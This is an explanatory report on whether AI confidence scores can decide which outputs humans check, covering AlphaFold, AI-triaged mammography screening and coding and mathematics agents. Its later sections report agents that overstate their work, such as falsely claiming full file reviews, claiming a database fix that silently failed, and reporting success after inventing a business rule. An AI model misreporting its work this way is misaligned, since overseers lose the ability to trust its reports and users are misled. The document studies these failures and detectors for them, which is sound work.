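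Choosing the most confident predictions made the results worse. The most successful method, AF-cluster, runs AlphaFold 2 on different groups of related sequences to get more varied predictions. About 30% of its predictions matched neither measured shape, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked ones. AF-cluster found the less common shape for 18 proteins, but filtering for high confidence kept only seven of those.

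In another test, Chakravarty and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 to rank the two real shapes of each protein. It ranked the more stable shape higher half the time, no better than chance. The same method had worked well for picking correct structures of 283 other proteins.

For RfaH, a bacterial protein with a known intermediate state, AlphaFold's confident prediction did not match that intermediate. This is evidence against the idea that confident predictions matching neither shape are real intermediates that nobody has measured yet. Confidence was more useful for PimA, an enzyme from the tuberculosis bacterium. About 53% of the predictions for PimA matched none of its four known states, and nearly all of those had an average pLDDT below 70.

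### Why familiar proteins can get misleadingly high scores

RfaH also shows how training data can override other evidence. One end of the protein is a bundle of helices in the whole molecule, but experiments show that it folds into a sheet on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of that end alone, with no related sequences to compare. All 25 predictions were helices. They conclude that the model had memorized the helical structure, which was probably in its training data.

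Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar structures, so a familiar sequence is normally a good reason for confidence. During training, AlphaFold learns to estimate how closely its predictions match measured structures, which for most proteins show only one shape. A high confidence score is therefore good evidence that the protein can take the predicted shape. But a biologist may need to know which shape it takes at a higher temperature or with a drug attached, and resemblance to a known structure may provide no evidence about that.

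AlphaFold 3 predicts a closed shape for the human protein cereblon whether or not a drug-like molecule is attached. Experiments show that cereblon is open when nothing is attached, and Abramson and colleagues list this error among the model's limitations. Someone who wanted the open shape would instead get the shape cereblon takes when a molecule is attached.

AlphaFold can also wrongly give a protein the shape of a close relative. The human proteins BCCIPα and BCCIPβ share 80% of their sequence but have very different measured structures. The structure of BCCIPα was published after AlphaFold was trained. When Chakravarty and colleagues ran 3,755 predictions for BCCIPα, 54% had the shape of BCCIPβ and none had the measured shape of BCCIPα. However, BCCIPα was attached to another protein when it was measured, so it might look more like BCCIPβ on its own.

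BCCIPα was one of seven test proteins with a shape missing from the training data, and AlphaFold succeeded on only one of the seven. More varied sampling may help, since a later method, AFSample2, found the missing shape of one of the others. But *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that newer models still perform poorly. CFold, a retrained version of AlphaFold 2, predicted 57% of alternative shapes in its original test but consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose alternative shape was not in its training data.

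### Drug molecules unlike the training data

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a protein. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 measured structures newer than the models' training data. For each structure, they found the most similar training example by comparing the binding site and the ligand's position in it. All four models were less accurate on structures that were less similar to their closest training example. When the similarity was high, copying the ligand's position from that example worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

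The researchers also tested whether ipTM, a confidence score for how well the parts of a structure fit together, could separate right predictions from wrong ones. They used the best cutoff for each model and equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so guessing would be correct half the time. The cutoff classified 70% to 90% of predictions correctly for one model, but less than 75% for AlphaFold 3 and the other two. The cutoffs worked about as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones.

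A cutoff can still let through far more errors on unfamiliar molecules. Suppose it accepts 75% of right predictions and rejects 75% of wrong ones, for familiar and unfamiliar molecules alike. If 80 of 100 predictions for familiar molecules are right, it accepts 60 right predictions and 5 wrong ones, so 8% of the accepted predictions are wrong. If only 20 of 100 predictions for unfamiliar molecules are right, it accepts 15 right predictions and 20 wrong ones, so 57% are wrong.

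Confidence was even less helpful for choosing among each model's 25 predictions for the same molecule. The top-ranked prediction was usually not much better than one picked at random.

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable test in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with their own then-unpublished measurements of how ligands bind to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of 489 ligands to within 2 Å, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.76, and it did about as well on ligands chemically unlike those in its training data.

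The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs, so the binding site was familiar even when the ligand was new. Škrinjar and colleagues counted such a case as unfamiliar only if the ligand also sat in the site in a new way.

AlphaFold 3 did poorly when Mac1 changed shape. It predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swung open to make room for the ligand. All the AI models misplaced one ligand, AVI-4225, though AlphaFold 3 gave that ligand a pLDDT of 86. Kim and colleagues think the high score came from one part of the molecule, which resembles a natural binding partner of Mac1 and which the models placed well.

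High confidence in a ligand's position does not show that the ligand binds. Kim and colleagues took 2,340 molecules that laboratories had already tested against three other proteins and used AlphaFold 3's confidence to separate binders from non-binders. The AUROCs were 0.56, 0.61 and 0.46, so for one protein the ranking was slightly worse than chance. Docking scores achieved AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79, but they had an advantage because the molecules had been selected by docking.

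Running a second AI model is a weak check on the first. AlphaFold 3's errors on Mac1 correlated at 0.72 with those of Chai-1, a similar model, and at 0.45 with those of the docking program. If AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 agree, they may be making the same mistake, so agreement with a physics-based method is probably better evidence.

Newer systems are more accurate. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company related to Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of unfamiliar proteins and ligands. In May, the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open model for proteins and the complexes they form. But each new model needs its own confidence cutoff. In Škrinjar and colleagues' tests, the best cutoff ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, even though the two models have very similar designs.

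## Breast-cancer screening: an AI score sets how many radiologists read each scan

Breast screening is a good test of confidence-based checking because a cancer missed at screening often causes symptoms within a year or two, so some errors in unchecked results come to light even if nobody looks for them. By contrast, researchers will never measure most of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold has predicted. The best evidence on breast screening comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening or to screening in which an AI score determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram (breast X-ray).

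### How MASAI used the score

In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the control group had this double reading without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

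For most scans, the AI's result is in effect "no cancer", and a low score means high confidence in that result. The second radiologist is the human check. The score ranks scans and is not a probability of cancer. It was meant to put about a tenth of all scans at each level, so even a woman with a score of 10 probably doesn't have cancer.

3,800 scans (7.2%) scored 10 and went to two radiologists. Another 368 had no score, mostly because of software failures, and also went to two. The remaining scans, about 48,900 (92%), each went to one radiologist.

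A scan with a low score had only one reader, but that radiologist could still get it more attention if they had doubts about it. Radiologists in both groups could send a difficult case to a meeting where two colleagues reassessed it, and they could recall a woman because of symptoms she reported. Symptoms accounted for 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after looking at the images themselves. They had instructions to recall women with scores above 9.8 unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

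### Cancers found and work saved

The first results, in 2023, covered 80,033 women. According to a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined. The workload fell by 44.3%, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

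The table gives the results for all the women in the final analysis. The last three rows come from the trial's main outcome paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
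| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With 44% fewer readings, radiologists found 29% more cancers and had only seven more false positives. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew after the interim report because radiologists became used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more.

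Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. Sánchez points out that none of the three reports measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### What interval cancers add

Only the women whom radiologists recall have further tests, so the number of cancers found at screening can't show how many the radiologists missed. Other diagnostic studies have the same verification bias. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

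A woman with an interval cancer typically sees a doctor because she has noticed a symptom, such as a lump. Her AI score doesn't affect that, so interval cancers later provide independent evidence about the scans that only one radiologist read. In the earlier 1,000-result case, the team had no such evidence about the results it trusted.

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. They also give the sensitivity:

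sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This is 338/420, or 80.5%, for the AI group and 262/355, or 73.8%, for the control group.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. They narrowly could, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Some coverage, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), described the result as a 12% reduction, but with an interval this wide, the difference could easily be due to chance.

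This comparison covers whole groups of women, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the second reader. Suppose single reading caused radiologists to miss 15 additional cancers, while the AI's marks helped them catch 26 they would otherwise have missed. The AI group would still have 11 fewer interval cancers, and the harm from single reading would not show in the total.

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what scores the AI would have given the control group's scans. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said in January 2026 that her team was running the AI on those scans (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). The team could then compare the results of one reader and two readers on scans with similar scores, which would test confidence-based checking much more directly.

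### Missed cancers that stay hidden

Some missed cancers grow so slowly that they cause no symptoms before the next screening. If radiologists find them then, they count as newly detected cancers, so the interval cancer rate does not reflect the earlier miss. A Norwegian study by Larsen and colleagues used the same version of Transpara to score the previous scans of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers*, 38.3% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10 one round earlier. The other 61.7% had scored lower, so under MASAI's rule one radiologist would have read those earlier scans. Many of these cancers may not have been visible yet, or may not have existed. Lång's team also plans to study the next screening round.

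In situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, are especially likely to stay undetected if screening misses them. Allegretto reports a sensitivity for them of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, far above the figures for all cancers, probably because missed in situ cancers rarely cause symptoms and so are seldom counted.

Interval cancers can also make screening look worse than it was. For *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), radiologists at an American hospital reviewed the last normal mammograms of 148 women with interval cancers. They classified 17% of the cancers as reading errors and another 26% as having faint signs that someone could have acted on. Additional reading would not have found the 24% that could not be seen on the mammogram or the 6% that were truly new.

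An AI system gave a score of 8 or more to 90% of the scans with reading errors. This suggests that radiologists and AI often miss different cancers and can catch some of each other's mistakes.

### Removing the human reader

A Spanish trial called AITIC went further and tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial, which used the same version of Transpara on 31,301 women in Córdoba. The strategy automatically classified scans with scores from 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. For comparison, two radiologists also read every scan without AI.

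Of the 252 cancers found by either method, the AI strategy found 228 and standard reading found 198. Radiologists did 63.6% fewer readings under the AI strategy, but they recalled 5.5% of the women instead of 4.8%, a larger increase than the trial's criterion allowed.

| AI score | Scans | Known cancers | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, no human reader | 19,917 | 11 | 0.55 |
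| 8 to 10, two readers | 11,384 | 241 | 21 |

The AI strategy missed 11 of the 252 known cancers, or 4.4%, because no human read those scans. It missed another 13 that scored 8 or more, even though two radiologists read those scans with the AI's help. Cancer was 38 times as common among the scans that people read as among those they didn't, so the score separated higher-risk scans from lower-risk ones well.

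Reading the low-risk scans twice would have taken 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. Among the other scans, finding each cancer took 100 readings. A screening program with too few radiologists might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were in scans that radiologists read. The gain therefore came from AI support, and perhaps from chance differences between readers, rather than from leaving low-risk scans without a human reader. A program with enough staff could keep the AI support and still have a person read those scans.

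The true number of missed cancers was probably higher than 11, because standard reading misses cancers too. If standard reading had the same 73.8% sensitivity as in MASAI's control group, the low-risk scans would have contained about 15 cancers. Even 15 may be too low, because subtle cancers are harder for both people and AI to detect. Interval cancers can't show which strategy was safer, because both strategies were applied to every woman.

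The score may also be less reliable for tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image of the breast. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which made up about 9,150 of the unread scans. The known miss rate was therefore about 1 per 1,000, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary mammograms. But the numbers are small, and radiologists may have found more of the AI's misses because tomosynthesis shows more detail. A program that used the AI strategy alone would have missed all 11 cancers at screening.

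### How a displayed rating changes a radiologist's judgment

Keeping one reader for every scan, as MASAI did, protects against such errors only if the reader can disagree with the AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

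| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice, because real screening systems are wrong less often and no patient's care depended on the answers in the study. The comparison also combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones.

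In a more recent experiment, ten British screening readers examined 60 selected cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system. On the cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cases slightly less.

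If two unaided readers each found 71% of such cancers and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 8%. A single reader influenced by the AI would miss 61%. The 8% is too low because real readers tend to overlook some of the same cancers, and the 61% is imprecise because it comes from only ten readers. Even so, a system's confident errors may get fewer human checks, and those checks may be less effective.

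MASAI's researchers showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But the scores' influence can backfire when the proportion of cancers changes. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of 758 examinations showed cancer, but the AI's settings suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With AI support, radiologists' specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They caught 16 cancers they had missed without AI but missed 39 they had found without it.

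In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, however, radiologists who read 150 mammograms separated cancers from normal scans better with AI than without it. MASAI's radiologists also saw the scores as they worked, so its results include any harm from automation bias, and overall they did better than the control group. They may still have done worse on the cancers with low scores. A screening program could reduce that risk by hiding the score until the radiologist has recorded a judgment.

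### Why research results are harder to check this way

Breast screening is much more uniform than research. Every examination in MASAI was for the same disease, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. An AI laboratory may use one model for proofs, code and experimental designs.

Screening programs also know roughly how common cancer is. Doctors found about 8 cases per 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group and 7 in the control group, including interval cancers. If detection suddenly fell by half, a program would have reason to investigate. A research team usually has no comparable estimate of how many of its unchecked results are wrong.

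The biggest difference is that many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, and Sweden's cancer registries record the diagnosis whatever the AI score was. By contrast, an error in a proof or an analysis may stay hidden unless someone tries to build on the result. People are more likely to build on important results than on obscure ones, so the errors they find are a poor sample of all the errors.

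Even in screening, this evidence took years to collect. MASAI's interval cancer results came out nearly five years after the trial began, and a research team is unlikely to keep the same model that long.

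## Coding agents that judge their own patches

Feedback comes much faster in software than in breast screening. A coding agent's patch is a set of changes meant to fix a bug or add a feature, and automated tests can show within minutes whether it works. Researchers can test every patch, including the ones the agent is sure of, and compare the results with its confidence.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that judge their own patches, using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models at the start of 2026. Each model attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of problems from real software projects. A solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files.

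A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the first would succeed. Before the work began, it saw only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it saw the steps so far. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch. It could read and search the code but not run it, because it might otherwise have looked up the test results.

### Predicted and actual success

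| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

After reviewing the patches, all three models predicted more than twice as many successes as there were. Gemini gave most patches a close to 100% chance of success, whether or not they passed the tests.

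The confidence scores also ranked the patches poorly. Suppose 65 of 100 patches from the GPT agent are faulty, and a team has time to check 30. If the scores of good and faulty patches follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means that the 30 patches with the lowest scores would include about 22 faulty ones, compared with 19 or 20 in a random sample of 30.

With only 100 tasks per model, these AUROCs are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its ranking could be slightly worse than chance or moderately useful. The overconfidence is much more certain, because gaps of 34 to 55 points are far too large to come from sampling error.

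GPT's reviews had a Brier score of 0.40. Giving every patch a 35% chance without opening it would have scored better, at 0.23. The Gemini and Claude reviewers also did worse than this kind of constant guess.

### How a finished patch raises confidence

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though a reviewer who has seen the patch has more information than one who has seen only the task. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a finished patch focuses more on how plausible it looks and less on how hard the task is.

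One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. It noted that the solution needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser is built on, and that this would be hard to get right without outside documentation. The reviewer of the finished patch saw that the new option handled different software versions sensibly, thought the logic seemed sound, and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

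Confidence fell while the agents were still working. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was larger on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points), so a team that treated falling confidence as a warning would, if anything, have stepped in more often on tasks Claude was going to solve.

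### Accurate numbers that barely rank the patches

For GPT, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the reviews from 42 points to 1. It left the patches in the same order, so the AUROC was still 0.58.

With a ranking that weak, accurate confidence scores must stay close to the average. Under the same bell-curve assumption, about nine in ten of the corrected scores would lie between 25% and 46%. A patch at the bottom of that range is somewhat more likely to be faulty than one at the top, but even a patch at the top is more likely to fail than to pass.

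The correction is still useful. With the 95% threshold from the earlier cost example, the corrected scores would send every patch to a person, which is right for an agent that fails two times out of three. But if a team can read only 30 of the 100 patches, the scores would help very little in choosing which ones.

The error is also unlikely to stay as low as 1 point on new tasks. Kaddour and colleagues don't state whether they tested the correction on separate tasks. In a new set of 100 tasks, the success rate alone would typically vary by about 5 points by chance.

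Improving calibration can make the ranking worse. The researchers combined each model's estimates from before and after the work. Taking the higher of the two gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but raised its overconfidence to 44 points. Taking the lower one reduced its overconfidence to 29 points, with an AUROC of 0.57. The results for Claude were similar. A team that reviews the least confident patches first should prefer the higher estimate, even though the lower one has the smaller calibration error.

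### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

The standard instruction was to review the patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. In another version, the agent had to look for problems, such as unusual inputs and gaps in the solution, before giving an estimate.

For example, the two reviewers disagreed about a patch for Open Library, an online book catalog, that was meant to include a missing identifier in search results. The patch added one line to a list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer found this consistent with how the code treated other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field before it reached the user. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

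Of the three models' 216 failed patches, 72% got at least 70% confidence after standard reviews, compared with 45% after bug-hunting reviews. A threshold of 70% would therefore have let through roughly 155 failed patches after standard reviews and 97 after bug-hunting ones.

A drop like this can come from better judgment or from lower confidence on good and faulty work alike, as with o3 on Humanity's Last Exam. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on good patches and on faulty ones.

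| Model | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT only lowered its estimates, which Platt scaling does better. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on the faulty patches than on the correct ones, so the instruction seems to have added information about which patches to check. Neither result is statistically significant on its own, and both need repeating on more tasks.

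The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Since an engineer's time costs far more, a small improvement in the ranking would pay for the difference. But given the GPT result, a team should test the instruction on its own patches and judge it by AUROC rather than calibration error, which improved for all three models.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agreement between different models was not a reliable check on their predictions in the study. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right, or about 11 tasks out of 87. Gemini's estimated chance of success averaged 99%, so nearly all of the shared predictions must have been predictions of success, and the models agreed because they were all optimistic.

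When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on only 44% of tasks. They were right in 38% of those agreements, which is better but still less than half.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini reviewed each other's patches. GPT gave Gemini's patches lower scores than its own, averaging 51% instead of 74%, but its AUROC on them was 0.39, so there is no sign it was better at spotting the faulty ones. Gemini gave GPT's patches 91%, more than it gave its own. These samples are too small to rank the models as reviewers, but they give no reason to expect that using another company's model as the reviewer solves the problem.

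A model can produce similar wrong patches across runs. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, and 44% of the patches passed. On 19 of the tasks, all five of its patches failed, and they resembled one another far more than patches for different tasks did. Someone who measured confidence by agreement between runs would have trusted many of these failed patches.

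Llama 4 failed in this way on 33 tasks. Based on the overlap Mehta reports, these included about 17 of the 19 tasks on which GPT-5 failed in the same way, compared with an expected 12 or 13 if the two models' failures had been unrelated. Every model failed on eight of the 50 tasks in every run. On such tasks, the obvious reading of the bug report seems to lead away from the real fix, so a second model is likely to make the same mistake.

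Instructions given before the work did little to prevent these misreadings. When GPT-5 had to explain its understanding of the bug before editing anything, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. When it had to write a failing test first, the rate was 44.0%. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug in advance and gave the models the old bug report. Every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs.

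### Agents that see the results of their commands

The best evidence for agents' confidence comes from *Last Step Matters*, in which Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step of a task. One test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The confidence stated at the last step had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.85 and 0.87 for three open models, far above those of the patch reviewers.

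One likely reason is that these agents had run commands and seen the results, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read. The models and tasks also differed. Some of the ranking may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, as it did for the agents that Hathidara trained to predict their own failures. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

Li and colleagues also found an average AUROC of 0.85 on questions that require long web searches, but the confidence scores were much too high. The agents' final confidence averaged 65%, with a calibration error of 34 points. A 90% confidence threshold flagged 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. About 62% of all answers were wrong, so of every 100 answers, people would check about 54 and accept 46, of which about 15 would be wrong. People would need to check far fewer answers than with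 random checking to catch as many errors, but a third of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

Timing also mattered. Halfway through a web search, none of the confidence measures had an average AUROC above 0.60, because the agents often dropped one line of search and began another. Halfway through a terminal task, the AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.78. Commands that change files are harder to abandon than a search, so early confidence in a terminal task may depend more on work that ends up in the result.

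*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) measured a model's confidence before it started terminal tasks, when it had seen only the description. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and an easier set, OpenThoughts-TBLite.

| Model | Overconfidence, easier tasks | Overconfidence, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, a large open model | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B, a small model trained for terminal tasks | 22 points | 24 points |
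| Qwen3.5-9B, the small model it was built from | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen solved it in none.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize a successful attempt afterward. Each model read the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen at the same task, scored them, and chose the one it judged best. On the easier set, a random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect choice 85%. GLM's choices succeeded 65% of the time and Qwen's 54%. Reading the logs helped, but even GLM achieved only about half of the possible improvement over random choice. On one task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had worked.

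### What newer agents report about their own work

An agent rarely states its confidence as a percentage. It ends with a written report, and a statement that the job is complete serves as high confidence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such reports with logs of what the agents had done. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within what each model could read at once.

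The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 68% of the runs. In 53% of those runs, the agent falsely reported a full review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unread files. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of its 100 runs, more than any other model, and falsely claimed to have done so in 39 of the other 53.

The researchers planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%. An admission was therefore a good reason to check a run, but only 13% of runs contained one. Redoing just those runs would have recovered at most 22% of the missed defects, because the rest were in runs where the agent admitted no gap.

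These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues used long jobs with evidence scattered across files because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Both results can be true, since an agent may describe a short job honestly and still overstate its work on a long one.

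*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what those records supported. Some of the unsupported claims may still have been true.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database by creating the missing tables, but its code discarded every command to create a table because each one began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

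Agents' reports of failure seem much more reliable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. A team can therefore usually believe an agent that reports a problem, but it can't treat the lack of such a report as a sign of success.

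Checking the report against the agent's records works better than relying on the report alone. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that reads both and looks for the kinds of false claim they had identified. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find false claims. Such a detector can show that an agent never ran a test it claims to have run, but it can't show that the work is right. An agent can do everything it reports and still misunderstand the task, as GPT-5 seems to have done on Mehta's tasks.

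### Work without tests

Tests exposed most of the errors in these studies, but many research tasks have no such tests. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only coding, where a patch passes or fails, and that data analysis and experimental design have no clear right answer to compare with.

Business software is an intermediate case. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent wrote code to carry out tasks in a company's planning system. The agent could fix coding mistakes because they produced error messages, but poor business decisions usually produced none. In one case the agent made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, and the code based on that rule ran without errors. The agent almost always reported success, and the researchers found the wrong outcomes only by running a separate checking program.

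For some research work, nobody can write a program to check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff had to judge the designs themselves and found none useful. Correcting GPT's confidence took test results for 100 patches, which a computer can produce with little human effort. To do the same for experimental designs, a laboratory would need experts to judge 100 of them.

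## A mathematics agent that withholds proofs it doubts

Expert judgment is just as scarce in mathematics, where often only a few people can tell whether a new proof is right. Google DeepMind therefore built Aletheia, an agent that checks its own proofs and returns only the ones that pass. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Of the three checking rules, Aletheia uses the filter, which shows people only high-confidence results. Its confidence rating is a pass or a fail instead of a percentage.

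### How Aletheia judges its own proofs

Aletheia has three parts, all of which use Google's Gemini models. A Generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, a Verifier looks for errors in it, and a Reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves a proof. If it approves none within a limited number of attempts, Aletheia returns no solution.

Feng and colleagues made the Verifier a separate part because they had noticed that a model can find flaws it missed while writing a proof if it is given the finished proof without the reasoning behind it. They suggest this may be because training encourages a model to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. However, the Verifier is still the same kind of model as the one that wrote the proof, and coding agents that reviewed patches by another copy of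 themselves were badly overconfident.

On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 and scored 98.3% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right. If the figures were exactly 60% and 82%, Aletheia would get about 49 of every 100 exercises right, get 11 wrong and leave 40 unanswered. Feng and colleagues say that leaving problems unanswered made their work with mathematicians more efficient, because nobody had to read hopeless attempts.

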